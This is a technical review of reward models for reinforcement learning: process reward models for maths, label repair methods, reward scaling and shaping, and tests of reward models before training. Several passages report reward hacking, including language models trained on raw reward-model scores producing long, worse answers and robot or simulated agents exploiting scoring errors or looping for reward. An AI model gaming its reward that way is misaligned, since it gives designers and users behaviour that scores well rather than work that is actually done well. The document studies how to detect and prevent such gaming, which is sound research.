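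Their main test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A reward model has to find that step or recognise that the whole solution is correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model cannot do well by approving everything. The last column of the table gives the percentage of right answers when the model picks one of eight solutions, averaged over seven other test sets.

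| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

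Human labels gave the best average F1 from the least data, even though they covered only MATH problems. The newer Monte Carlo labels did best on GSM8K, where a capable completer seldom fails after a correct step, but their F1 fell sharply on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on them located the first error in only 12 per cent of flawed solutions and approved only 54 per cent of correct ones.

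The comparison between Monte Carlo and language-model labels is the best controlled because both are applied to the same solutions. The human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, has different solutions as well as different labels, so the advantage of human labels could partly come from better-chosen examples.

The order reverses when the reward models pick one of eight solutions, though the three leading sources are only a point apart and a majority vote (66.2) beat them all. This test counts only final answers, and a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, as 521 solutions in ProcessBench do. The model trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the faulty step in an average of 3.8 per cent of these, and the model trained on human labels in 38.2 per cent. A reward model that detects such faults may reject a solution with the right answer and so score lower on this test.

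This helps explain why Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023. Their reward model beat one trained on PRM800K at picking solutions to MATH problems, but they measured success by the final answer. They also noted that their dataset was larger and more similar to the solutions the model had to judge. Returns can therefore replace human labels fairly well for choosing answers, but much less well for finding mistakes.

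Math-Shepherd also worked better as a training reward than a single score for the whole solution. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, with a reward after each step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. With an outcome reward model, which scores only the whole solution, it reached 81.8 and 31.3 per cent. After the step-by-step training, however, Math-Shepherd was worse than a majority vote at choosing among the trained model's solutions to 500 MATH problems. The researchers suspect that it was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

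Zhang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of score need to be combined differently across steps. Human labels mark whether each step is correct, so multiplying the scores gives a sensible probability that the whole solution is correct. A Monte Carlo score already accounts for later steps, so multiplying can understate the chance of success. If the completer has an 80 per cent chance of success after each of three steps, the product is only 0.51. The score of the last step worked better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or the lowest score worked better for the others.

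### Correcting labels that misjudge the step

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep a solution for training only if the language model and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40 per cent of the 860,000 solutions, and a reward model trained on them found errors as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. Hard and soft labels had performed about the same before the filtering, but hard labels did much better after it. A soft label of 0.3 for a correct step trains the reward model to score correct steps too low. The labels that best replaced human judgement were therefore no longer average returns.

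In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to clean the labels without help from a larger model. They measured how often the completer solves a problem from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. When self-confidence was low, the completer tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even after correct steps. When self-confidence was high, it located the first error correctly more often, and its wrong labels were usually a step or two late, because it had corrected the first mistake.

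SCAN therefore trains mainly on problems that the completer usually solves. It treats solutions with the right answer as correct throughout and samples continuations only for those with a wrong answer. If $c_t$ is the success rate after step $t$ and $t_e$ is the first step with no successes, the label is

$$\hat y_t = \begin{cases} \min(c_t / SC,\, 1) & \text{if } t_e - t \le 2 \\ 1 & \text{for earlier steps} \end{cases}$$

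Dividing by $SC$, the rate at which the completer solves the problem, makes labels from weak and strong completers easier to combine. A success rate of 0.4 just before the apparent error becomes 0.5 if the completer solves the problem 80 per cent of the time, and 0.8 if it solves it 50 per cent of the time. With a completer of 1.5 billion parameters, SCAN used 6 per cent of the usual computation for sampling.

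Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful continuation and check whether a later step explicitly corrects the step under test. If one does, the continuation counts as a failure. Suppose five of eight continuations from the false claim about 481 succeed, and all five include the correction that 481 is 13 × 37. The hard label changes from 1 to 0. It would stay at 1 if even one of the five fixed the mistake without stating the correction. This check raised agreement with human labels to between 67 and 71 per cent, which is still low.

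They then trained the reward model in several rounds. After each round, the model's own score replaced any label that differed from it by more than a threshold, which fell from 0.3 to 0.1. This risks replacing correct labels with the model's errors and then training on them, but it improved results. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the check for corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. The score for the claim about 481 fell from 88.9 to 35.8, and the score for the correct conversion to 23 rose from 40.3 to 89.1.

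The table compares the repaired labels with human ones. All four reward models have 7 billion parameters and come from the same Qwen2.5-Math family.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| SCAN (Ding and colleagues) | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |
| Noise-aware training (Xie and colleagues) | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
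| Agreement filter (Zhang and colleagues) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

SCAN and noise-aware training beat human labels on average, but only because of their results on the two easier test sets. On OlympiadBench, SCAN's model found 44 per cent of errors, against 36 per cent for the model trained on human labels, but it approved only 48 per cent of correct solutions, against 87 per cent. A policy trained on its scores would often lose reward for correct solutions. The completer's ability still seems to limit the quality of the labels on hard problems.

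Only the filter that used a much larger language model did better than human labels on all four sets. Its reward model also beat that larger model, which scored 61.2 when Zhang and colleagues used it to judge the solutions directly, so the Monte Carlo labels probably helped. But o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 87.9 with no special training for the task. A designer who can pay for a strong reasoning model to read every step may not need return-based labels.

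Human labels are still needed to evaluate other labeling methods. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that they are expensive and limited in scale but provide the benchmarks for those methods. Without the human-labeled solutions in ProcessBench, the best-of-eight results would have suggested that Monte Carlo labels were slightly better than human ones.

### Spending samples and reporting doubt

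Other researchers accept the success rate as the target and try to estimate it more accurately. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with six continuations per step and add more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. If three of the first six succeed, the standard error is 0.20, and 32 continuations would reduce it to about 0.09. If all six succeed, the extra samples are probably more useful elsewhere.

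The method decides when to stop sampling by sorting continuations into three groups, based on their length and the average probability of their words, and measuring the uncertainty within each group. The final estimate weights each group's success rate by its size, so it equals $K/N$, the total number of successes divided by the total number of continuations. The grouping therefore affects how many samples a step gets, but the label has the same bias as an ordinary $K/N$ estimate.

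Ma and colleagues built a dataset of about 200,000 examples this way. With the resulting reward model guiding its search, a 9-billion-parameter language model solved 76.2 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. This was more than with any other reward model they tried. They also write that their training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K. If the same 500 problems were used for both training and testing, the figure overstates how well the model would do on new problems.

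A reward model can also learn how far to trust its own scores. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, present BetaPRM, which predicts a distribution over possible success rates instead of a single number. The distribution has a mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the model is confident. Its standard deviation is

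$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

Training maximizes the probability of the observed $K$ successes in $N = 16$ continuations under the predicted distribution. Suppose the model predicts a mean of 0.75 and eight continuations succeed. If the model is completely certain of that mean, the predicted chance of eight or fewer successes is only about 3 per cent, so the penalty is large. With $\kappa = 4$, the chance is about 17 per cent and the penalty is smaller. An extra penalty discourages high confidence when the mean is far from the observed rate.

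Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images. They used it to choose one of 16 solutions, penalising steps with high uncertainty. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with an ordinary process reward model, depending on the underlying network. They also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop generating solutions and which doubtful steps to retry, which reduced generated text by 17 to 34 per cent and slightly improved accuracy.

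BetaPRM's ability to detect wrong steps barely changed. Its F1 rose from 60.7 to 61.9 with one network and fell from 61.5 to 61.0 with another. This is expected, because $\kappa$ measures confidence about the completer's success rate, not about whether the step is correct. If the completer almost always repairs a certain kind of mistake, BetaPRM can learn to give that mistake a high score with high confidence.

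## Limiting and scaling the model's output

A predicted return can be any size, unlike the success rates used as labels in mathematics, which lie between 0 and 1. Designers usually adjust the prediction before using it as the reward.

Returns have different scales in different tasks. Shelving a cup might give a return of 0 or 1, while folding a shirt with a reward of −1 per step might give −10,000. Learning algorithms have settings that suit rewards of a particular size. One is the size of the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting unpredictably, which keeps the agent exploring. A bonus that works well with rewards of around 1 has almost no effect when rewards are around 1,000.

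Training also steers the policy toward extreme errors in the model's predictions. Suppose no attempt at the cup has returned more than 1, but the model predicts 50 for one strange grasp. A policy that reaches this grasp one time in fifty and otherwise fails gets the same average score as a policy that always succeeds.

Human ratings don't have this problem because they can't exceed the top of the rating scale. A return-trained model that replaces them needs similar limits for the rest of the system to work as before.

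### Ways to scale a prediction

In the table, $x$ is a return or a prediction, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of such values, and $c$ is a constant that the designer chooses.

| Method | Formula | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | $\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$ | One outlier squeezes all other values together |
| Clipping to $[a,b]$ | $\max(a, \min(x, b))$ | All values beyond a limit become equal |
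| Tanh | $\tanh(x/c)$, between −1 and 1 | Differences between extreme values almost vanish |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(x/c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/c}}$, between 0 and 1 | The same |
| Standardising | $\frac{x - \mu}{s}$ | No upper or lower limit |
| Bins | $\sum_b p(b)\, v(b)$ | The designer has to fix the range in advance |

IRCR uses min-max scaling, which Gangwani and colleagues justify by arguing that only the relative values of the rewards need to be right. If the stored returns run from 0 to 10, a return of 10 becomes 1.0. If a single return of 1,000 is added, perhaps from a faulty recording, the same 10 becomes 0.01. The order of the episodes hasn't changed, but the difference between the worst and best ordinary attempts is a hundredth of what it was, and an entropy bonus could easily outweigh it. In a large store, a designer can use the 1st and 99th percentiles as the limits and clip returns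 outside them. If the 1,000 was a genuine success, though, clipping removes most of its advantage over the other returns.

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 is standard for Atari games. An action that gains 10 points then earns the same reward as one that gains 1,000, so an agent may prefer frequent small gains to a rare large one. Christiano and colleagues considered clipping unsuitable for simulated robots, where the relative size of rewards matters for learning.

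Tanh and the sigmoid flatten out gradually. With $c = 1$, raising the raw score from 0 to 2 lifts the sigmoid from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 2 to 6 adds only about 0.12. Pushing a high score higher therefore adds little to the policy's reward, whether the rise reflects better behaviour or an error in the model. Lee and colleagues limited their reward model with tanh and found that its output followed the true reward reasonably well, though on a different scale.

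The constant $c$ should be about as large as the usual spread of the predictions. If the model predicts −50 for one state and −100 for another, a sigmoid with $c = 1$ gives practically 0 for both.

Flattening also makes a policy more cautious. Suppose one strategy always scores 2, and another scores 0 half the time and 6 the other half. The second has the higher average raw score (3 against 2), but after a sigmoid the first has the higher average (0.88 against 0.75). This helps if the scores of 6 are errors, but if they are correct, the designer has changed the task.

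Standardising corrects the scale of the predictions but doesn't limit extreme errors, because a prediction 20 standard deviations above the mean is still 20 standard deviations above it afterwards. Christiano and colleagues set the standard deviation of the learned reward to 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let them keep the training settings that suited the games' own rewards. They also trained several reward models and standardised each one's output before averaging, so a model with unusually large outputs couldn't dominate the average.

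### Predicting a distribution over bins

The RECAP value model divides the range of possible returns into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. Amin and colleagues train it like a classifier, with the bin that contains the recorded return as the correct answer. The predicted value is the average of the bins' values, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot fall outside the bins' range. The probabilities also distinguish a state equally likely to lead to success or failure from one that reliably leads to a return in between.

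To use one model for many tasks, Amin and colleagues scale the values for each task to between −1 and 0, based on the length of that task's longest episode. The same difference in value therefore represents different amounts of time in different tasks. If the longest episodes last 200 seconds for folding a T-shirt and 600 for assembling a box, a rise of 0.1 means 20 seconds saved on the shirt and 60 on the box.

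A range based on episode length may leave no room for a failure penalty. In the earlier example with a penalty of 1,000, the careful way of shelving a cup had a value of −140.5 and the quick way −268. Suppose the longest episode takes 200 steps, and the designer divides returns by 200 and puts everything below −1 in the lowest bin. A quick success now counts as −0.3, a careful one as −0.45 and any failure as −1:

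$$\text{quick: } 0.8(-0.3) + 0.2(-1) = -0.44 \qquad \text{careful: } 0.95(-0.45) + 0.05(-1) \approx -0.48$$

The limit removes most of the penalty, so the quick way now ranks higher. Extending the range to −1,100 would restore the original ranking, but each bin would then cover about 5.5 steps instead of 1.

### Longer episodes collect more reward

Even when the reward for each step is limited, the total for an episode can grow with its length. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1. An attempt that receives 0.3 at each of 100 steps totals 30, while a quick success that receives 0.9 at each of 10 steps totals 9. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to take longer than necessary.

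Discounting may not solve this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the slow attempt still has the higher discounted return, 19.0 against 8.6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the quick one does, 5.9 against 3.0, but the agent then gives almost no weight to rewards more than a few dozen steps away.

Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step reverses the order. The slow attempt now earns $30 - 100 = -70$ and the quick one $9 - 10 = -1$. However, when every reward is negative, the agent benefits from ending the episode early, even by failing. If knocking the cup off the table ends the episode, and the agent does this after 5 steps that each score 0.1, it earns $5 \times (0.1 - 1) = -4.5$, much better than the slow attempt's −70. Failure therefore needs its own penalty, as in RECAP.

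Standardising can have the same effect by accident, since it subtracts the mean from the reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues avoided this on the robot tasks because they had replaced early endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. When all episodes have the same number of steps, subtracting a constant lowers every total by the same amount. When episode lengths vary, dividing rewards by a positive number is still safe, but subtracting a constant can change which behaviour earns the highest total.

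Making every episode equally long also removes the original problem. If the quick, successful episode continued to step 100 and the cup stayed on the shelf, with a reward of 0.9 per step, its return would be 90, compared with 30 for the slow attempt.

### Rewarding the change in predicted value

If the model predicts the return still to come, a designer can reward the change in the prediction, as several of the robot systems do. Without discounting, all the intermediate values cancel:

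$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) = V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

The total reward depends only on the states where the episode starts and ends. If $V$ lies between 0 and 1, no episode can earn more than 1, however long it lasts. The robot earns nothing for holding the cup in place or for going through a loop that returns to the same state. If it raises the value from 0.3 to 0.7 by gripping the cup, it gains 0.4, which it loses when it puts the cup down again.

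Penalties for losing progress are essential. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalized for moving away from it, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

Clipping the change in value between steps can bring back loops in which the robot gains reward by repeatedly dropping the cup and picking it up. Suppose the designer limits each change to between −0.1 and 0.1. Dropping the cup lowers the value by 0.4 in one step, but the robot loses only 0.1 in reward. Picking it up slowly over four steps adds 0.1 per step, so the robot gains 0.3 each time it repeats the cycle. The designer should therefore limit the values before subtracting them, instead of limiting the difference.

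#### When the best policy stays the same

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such a reward can be added to a task's own reward without changing which policies are best. The extra reward has to take the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$, called the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. A model's predicted value can serve as $\Phi$. The discounted sum of the extra rewards over an episode is

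$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy does not affect $\Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is 0 wherever an episode can end, the first term disappears and every policy's return from the same start changes by the same amount. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 if $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. Under these conditions the best policies stay the best, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the order of all other policies is also unchanged. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other extra reward based on transitions between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every task.

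If the reward is a plain difference, without the factor $\gamma$ in the formula, the loop from 0.3 to 0.7 and back earns $0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. With the correct formula, it earns −0.057, the same as standing still at 0.3 for two steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still earn a positive reward. Here the first step earns 0.33, and an algorithm that looks only a step or two ahead might pursue it.

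Time limits can break the guarantee. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that if training stops each episode after a fixed number of steps, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ remains and depends on the state the policy reaches. In a 200-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, this term is still 13 per cent of the final potential.

Setting the final potential to 0 has its own drawbacks. If the only task reward comes from reaching a goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives this example, and its method leaves the final potential unchanged.

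*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a worse case, in which an agent crosses a grid that contains lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, as a fraction of the greatest distance, so it is negative everywhere except at the goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode, which raises the potential to 0. Halfway across, the agent immediately earns an extra reward of 0.5 for stepping into lava, compared with about 0.12 for the best ordinary step forward. Over a full episode, the extra rewards total the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward can teach it to avoid the lava. A robot whose predicted value is minus the number of steps remaining has the same problem. If dropping the cup ends the episode with 100 steps to go, the robot earns a reward of 100 for dropping it.

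#### When the change is the only reward

The guarantee applies when the agent still receives the task reward, but a return-trained model often has to supply the whole reward. With a final potential of 0 and no other reward, every policy would earn $-\Phi(s_0)$, so there would be nothing to learn. The model's prediction for the final state therefore has to count toward the total reward. Without discounting, the best policy is then the one that ends in the state the model scores highest. If the model overrates that state, the policy will learn to finish there.

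Rewarding the change in predicted value still reduces the damage from many errors. Suppose the model overestimates a state's value by 0.5. If the raw prediction is the reward, the robot gains an extra 0.5 for every step it stays in that state. If the change is the reward, the robot gains the extra 0.5 once, on entering the state, and loses it on leaving. A designer who can measure the real outcome of new episodes should add that outcome to the reward at the end of each episode and set the final potential to 0.

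### Preference As Reward

The most detailed comparison of these choices comes from language models and uses a reward model trained on human-style preferences, not returns. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward, or PAR, which scores an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

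Here $r$ is the reward model's raw score for the new answer, and $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ is its score for one of $M$ reference answers, which the language model wrote before reinforcement learning began. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each term is the probability that the new answer would be preferred to that reference. At the start of training the new answers resemble the references, so the score differences are close to 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. Improvements in the raw score therefore raise the final reward a lot at first and less later. Fu and colleagues used ten references by default but found that one worked about as well.

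The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model, on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the better of two answers about 70 per cent of the time. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The win rates in the table are adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. The MT-Bench test is scored from 0 to 10.

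| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised with a running mean | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling with running limits | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Three further methods changed the reward model without adjusting its output. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7 per cent. The other two, a penalty on large scores and a separate output for length, both ended with a win rate of 0 per cent.

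When the raw score was the reward, the model's answers became more than twice as long and much worse. In a later experiment, a model trained on raw scores was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, and it described beaches and snorkelling but gave no prices.

Clipping failed, which shows that limits alone are not enough. The clipping range followed the running mean, so it probably moved up as scores rose and let the policy keep gaining from higher scores. Min-max scaling also used running limits, but it divides by the range, so each further rise in the score counts for less as the range grows. A fixed ceiling on the raw score did help in a separate test.

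Fu and colleagues think PAR helps mainly by keeping rewards small enough for PPO's value network to learn from. They prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but with their $\gamma$ of 0.999 this bound is a million, which is too loose to explain much. Their experiments are better evidence, because PAR made less difference with GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers within a group and needs no value network. With GRPO on one model, Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better than PAR, with a win rate of about 84 per cent against 81.

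All the models in the table come from the end of one pass through the data, which favours methods that don't deteriorate late in training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best result reached during training. Its main benefit is giving the designer more time to stop training before the answers get worse. When they continued for a second pass, PAR's win rate held up while those of min-max scaling and weight averaging fell.

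PAR would need adapting for a return-trained model. A difference between two predicted returns is not on the Bradley–Terry scale, so its sigmoid is not the probability of a preference. If returns are 0 or 1, the output would only range from 0.27 to 0.73, and if returns are measured in time steps, it would be close to 0 or 1 for almost all differences. A designer would have to divide the difference by a suitable constant $c$ and choose references with similar starting positions. Fu and colleagues tested PAR only on dialogue, so its benefit for robots or mathematics is unknown.

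### Errors that a limit cannot correct

Limiting the reward reduces how much the policy can gain from an error in the model's predictions. If the model predicts 50 for the strange grasp and the designer clips the reward at 1, a policy that reaches the grasp one time in fifty gains only 0.02 on average, and would do far better by learning to shelve the cup. But if the model predicts 0.9 for shelving the cup, a policy that reaches the strange grasp every time still receives more reward than one that always shelves the cup.

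Tanh, the sigmoid, standardising and min-max scaling all keep the model's scores in the same order. If the model scores a cup dragged up the wall at 3 and a clean placement at 2, a sigmoid turns these into 0.95 and 0.88, and the policy still scores higher by dragging. Clipping scores at 2 would make the two equal, so the policy would have no reason to prefer either.

When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO on the raw score, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent. With PAR, the win rate still fell, but only to about 62 per cent. They found that the reward model's preference scores matched the judge's verdicts well up to about 0.8 and less well above that. A sigmoid reaches 0.8 at a raw difference of about 1.4, so in this experiment a rise in the raw difference from 2 to 6 would be entirely in the less reliable range. The policy still gets a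 higher reward at 6 than at 2, although the sigmoid makes the increase small.

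## Testing the model before a policy is trained on it

No scaling formula can correct a model that scores a bad grasp above a good one, so the designer has to look for such errors before training a policy. Six tests help, listed roughly from least to most effort: error on held-out episodes, ranking accuracy, calibration, response to a setback, behaviour on episodes from a newer policy, and agreement with fresh human judgements. The first four can use existing recordings, though someone has to mark the setbacks. The last two need new episodes or judgements.

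### Error on held-out episodes

Before training the reward model, the designer sets some episodes aside and later measures how far the model's predictions are from those episodes' returns. The designer has to set aside whole episodes because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and a model could do well on a test frame by memorizing the one before it.

The model's error is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the error from always predicting the average return. Even a perfect model has some error when outcomes are partly random. If the robot succeeds eight times in ten from some state, a perfect model predicts 0.8 there and has an average squared error of 0.16.

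In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a reward model's held-out error tracks the success of the policy trained on it. For three simulated robot-arm tasks, they trained a vision-language model to watch a whole episode and predict its progress score, a number from 1 to 5 computed from the simulator's own reward. To get reward models of varying accuracy, they saved copies at different stages of training and included the model from before training. They trained policies to convergence on each copy's scores. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69 per cent of the variation.

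The setting favoured this result. The copies came from successive stages of training, so their errors probably shrank together in most situations. Two fully trained models with equal average error could be wrong in quite different situations. The policy also received only one score per episode, so it could not collect an undeserved reward at every step. The training algorithm adjusted only the random noise fed into an existing policy, which limited how far behaviour could move from the original.

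The real-robot results are consistent with this, but they compare only two learned models. Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, RoboReward 8B, partly on human progress scores and partly on automatically generated labels. On their benchmark of 2,831 episodes, its mean error was 0.665 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.906 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

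| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

An overall error can also hide large differences between groups of episodes. On recordings from one two-armed robot, RoboReward 8B had a mean error of 1.394, more than twice its overall error. A designer should therefore report the error separately for each task, robot and type of outcome.

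### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a state occurs in 0.1 per cent of stored steps and the model scores it 10 too high. If every other prediction is perfect, the mean error is only 0.01. But if a policy receives the prediction as its reward and learns to stay in that state, its reward is wrong by 10 at every step there.

A held-out sample may not contain a rare state. If a state occurs in one episode in a thousand, a random sample of 500 episodes contains no instance of it about 61 per cent of the time.

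*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) concludes that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, as summarised in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

Assume that the true reward $r$ and the learned reward $\hat r$ depend only on the state and action, and that training finds the policy with the highest average learned reward per step. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of stored steps with a given state and action, and $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ the share of policy $\pi$'s own steps. Define

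$$\varepsilon = \sum_{s,a} D(s,a)\,\big|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big|, \qquad C_{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{D(s,a)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean error on the stored data, and $C_\pi$ is the largest factor by which the policy visits anything more often than the data does. The learned reward can misjudge the policy's average reward by at most $C_\pi\,\varepsilon$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned one. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the learned reward, any regret must come from underrating $\pi^*$ or overrating $\hat\pi$. If $J$ is the average true reward per step, then

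$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi}\big)\,\varepsilon$$

A policy that stays in the rare state has $C_{\hat\pi} = 1000$, and $1000 \times 0.01$ equals the full error of 10. If both factors are 1,000, guaranteeing that regret stays below 0.1 per step requires a mean error of 0.00005 or less. If a policy reaches anything absent from the data, its factor is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

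So a small enough error is safe when the data covers everything the policies do, but achieving an error that small may be impossible. The designer also can't calculate $C_{\hat\pi}$ in advance, because it depends on a policy that does not exist yet.

### Ranking accuracy

The next test measures how often the model gives the higher score to the episode with the higher return in pairs of held-out episodes. When episodes simply succeed or fail, the usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

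Easy pairs of successes and failures can inflate a reward model's AUROC. Luo and colleagues used Robometer, a reward model for robot video trained partly on outcomes, to score a robot arm's attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The drawer above it stood partly open. The AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures, but only 0.539 for successes against attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

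The overall figure is a weighted average over the types of failure. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17 per cent of failures, and most of the others made little progress and were easy to recognise:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

When Luo and colleagues trained the policy on Robometer's scores, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures nearly unchanged. A designer should therefore calculate ranking accuracy separately for each kind of failure, especially those that resemble success.

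*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks outcomes perfectly can still make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives almost the same score to everything the starting policy does. The proof covers tabular policies, which store separate numbers for each choice instead of using a network. For example, a model might score a shelved cup at 0.50, a dropped cup at 0.49 and a broken cup at 0. The order is right, but a policy that never breaks cups gets scores that differ by only 0.01. The designer can check for this by measuring the spread of scores on the starting policy's own episodes. The spread doesn't matter when the model only has to pick the best of several finished candidates, and the same paper notes that a perfect ranker is always optimal for that task.

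### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predictions match average returns. To test this, the designer groups held-out moments by predicted return and compares each group's average prediction with its average actual return. If the model predicts about 0.7 at 500 moments and only 250 lead to success, its predictions are too high in that range. The 500 moments should come from many episodes, since moments from the same episode share one outcome. The test also has to use the raw predictions, because applying a sigmoid or clipping them changes their scale.

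Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. A model that predicts the overall success rate for every input is calibrated on average but can't rank anything. If every correct prediction were halved, the ranking would still be perfect, but the model would be badly calibrated. Calibration matters most when a decision depends on a fixed threshold, such as keeping every episode with a predicted return above 0.8.

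If the model also predicts its own uncertainty, the designer can test that too. In BetaPRM, from Li and colleagues, a step's predicted success rate $\mu$ and confidence $\kappa$ imply that the success rate observed in $N$ continuations should have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N} \cdot \frac{N+\kappa}{\kappa+1}}$$

For $\mu = 0.75$, $\kappa = 4$ and $N = 16$, the predicted standard deviation of the observed rate is about 0.22. If $\mu$ were known exactly, sampling noise alone would give 0.11. If the observed rates for steps with these predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.11, the model's predicted uncertainty is too high.

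### Response to a setback

Most recorded steps move the task forward, so a model can look accurate just by raising its score over time. The designer can check for this by seeing whether the score falls when the robot drops something or undoes its own work.

Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-ValueRL*, combine a coarse test with a fine one. The coarse test divides an episode into subgoals, takes the predicted value halfway through each, and counts how often it is higher than in the previous subgoal. A model could get a perfect score just by predicting higher values as time passes, so the fine test checks whether the model distinguishes good actions from bad ones over short stretches. Xia and colleagues report that policies did better when their value models did better on these measures, but they tested only two tasks, inserting a chip and taking blocks apart.

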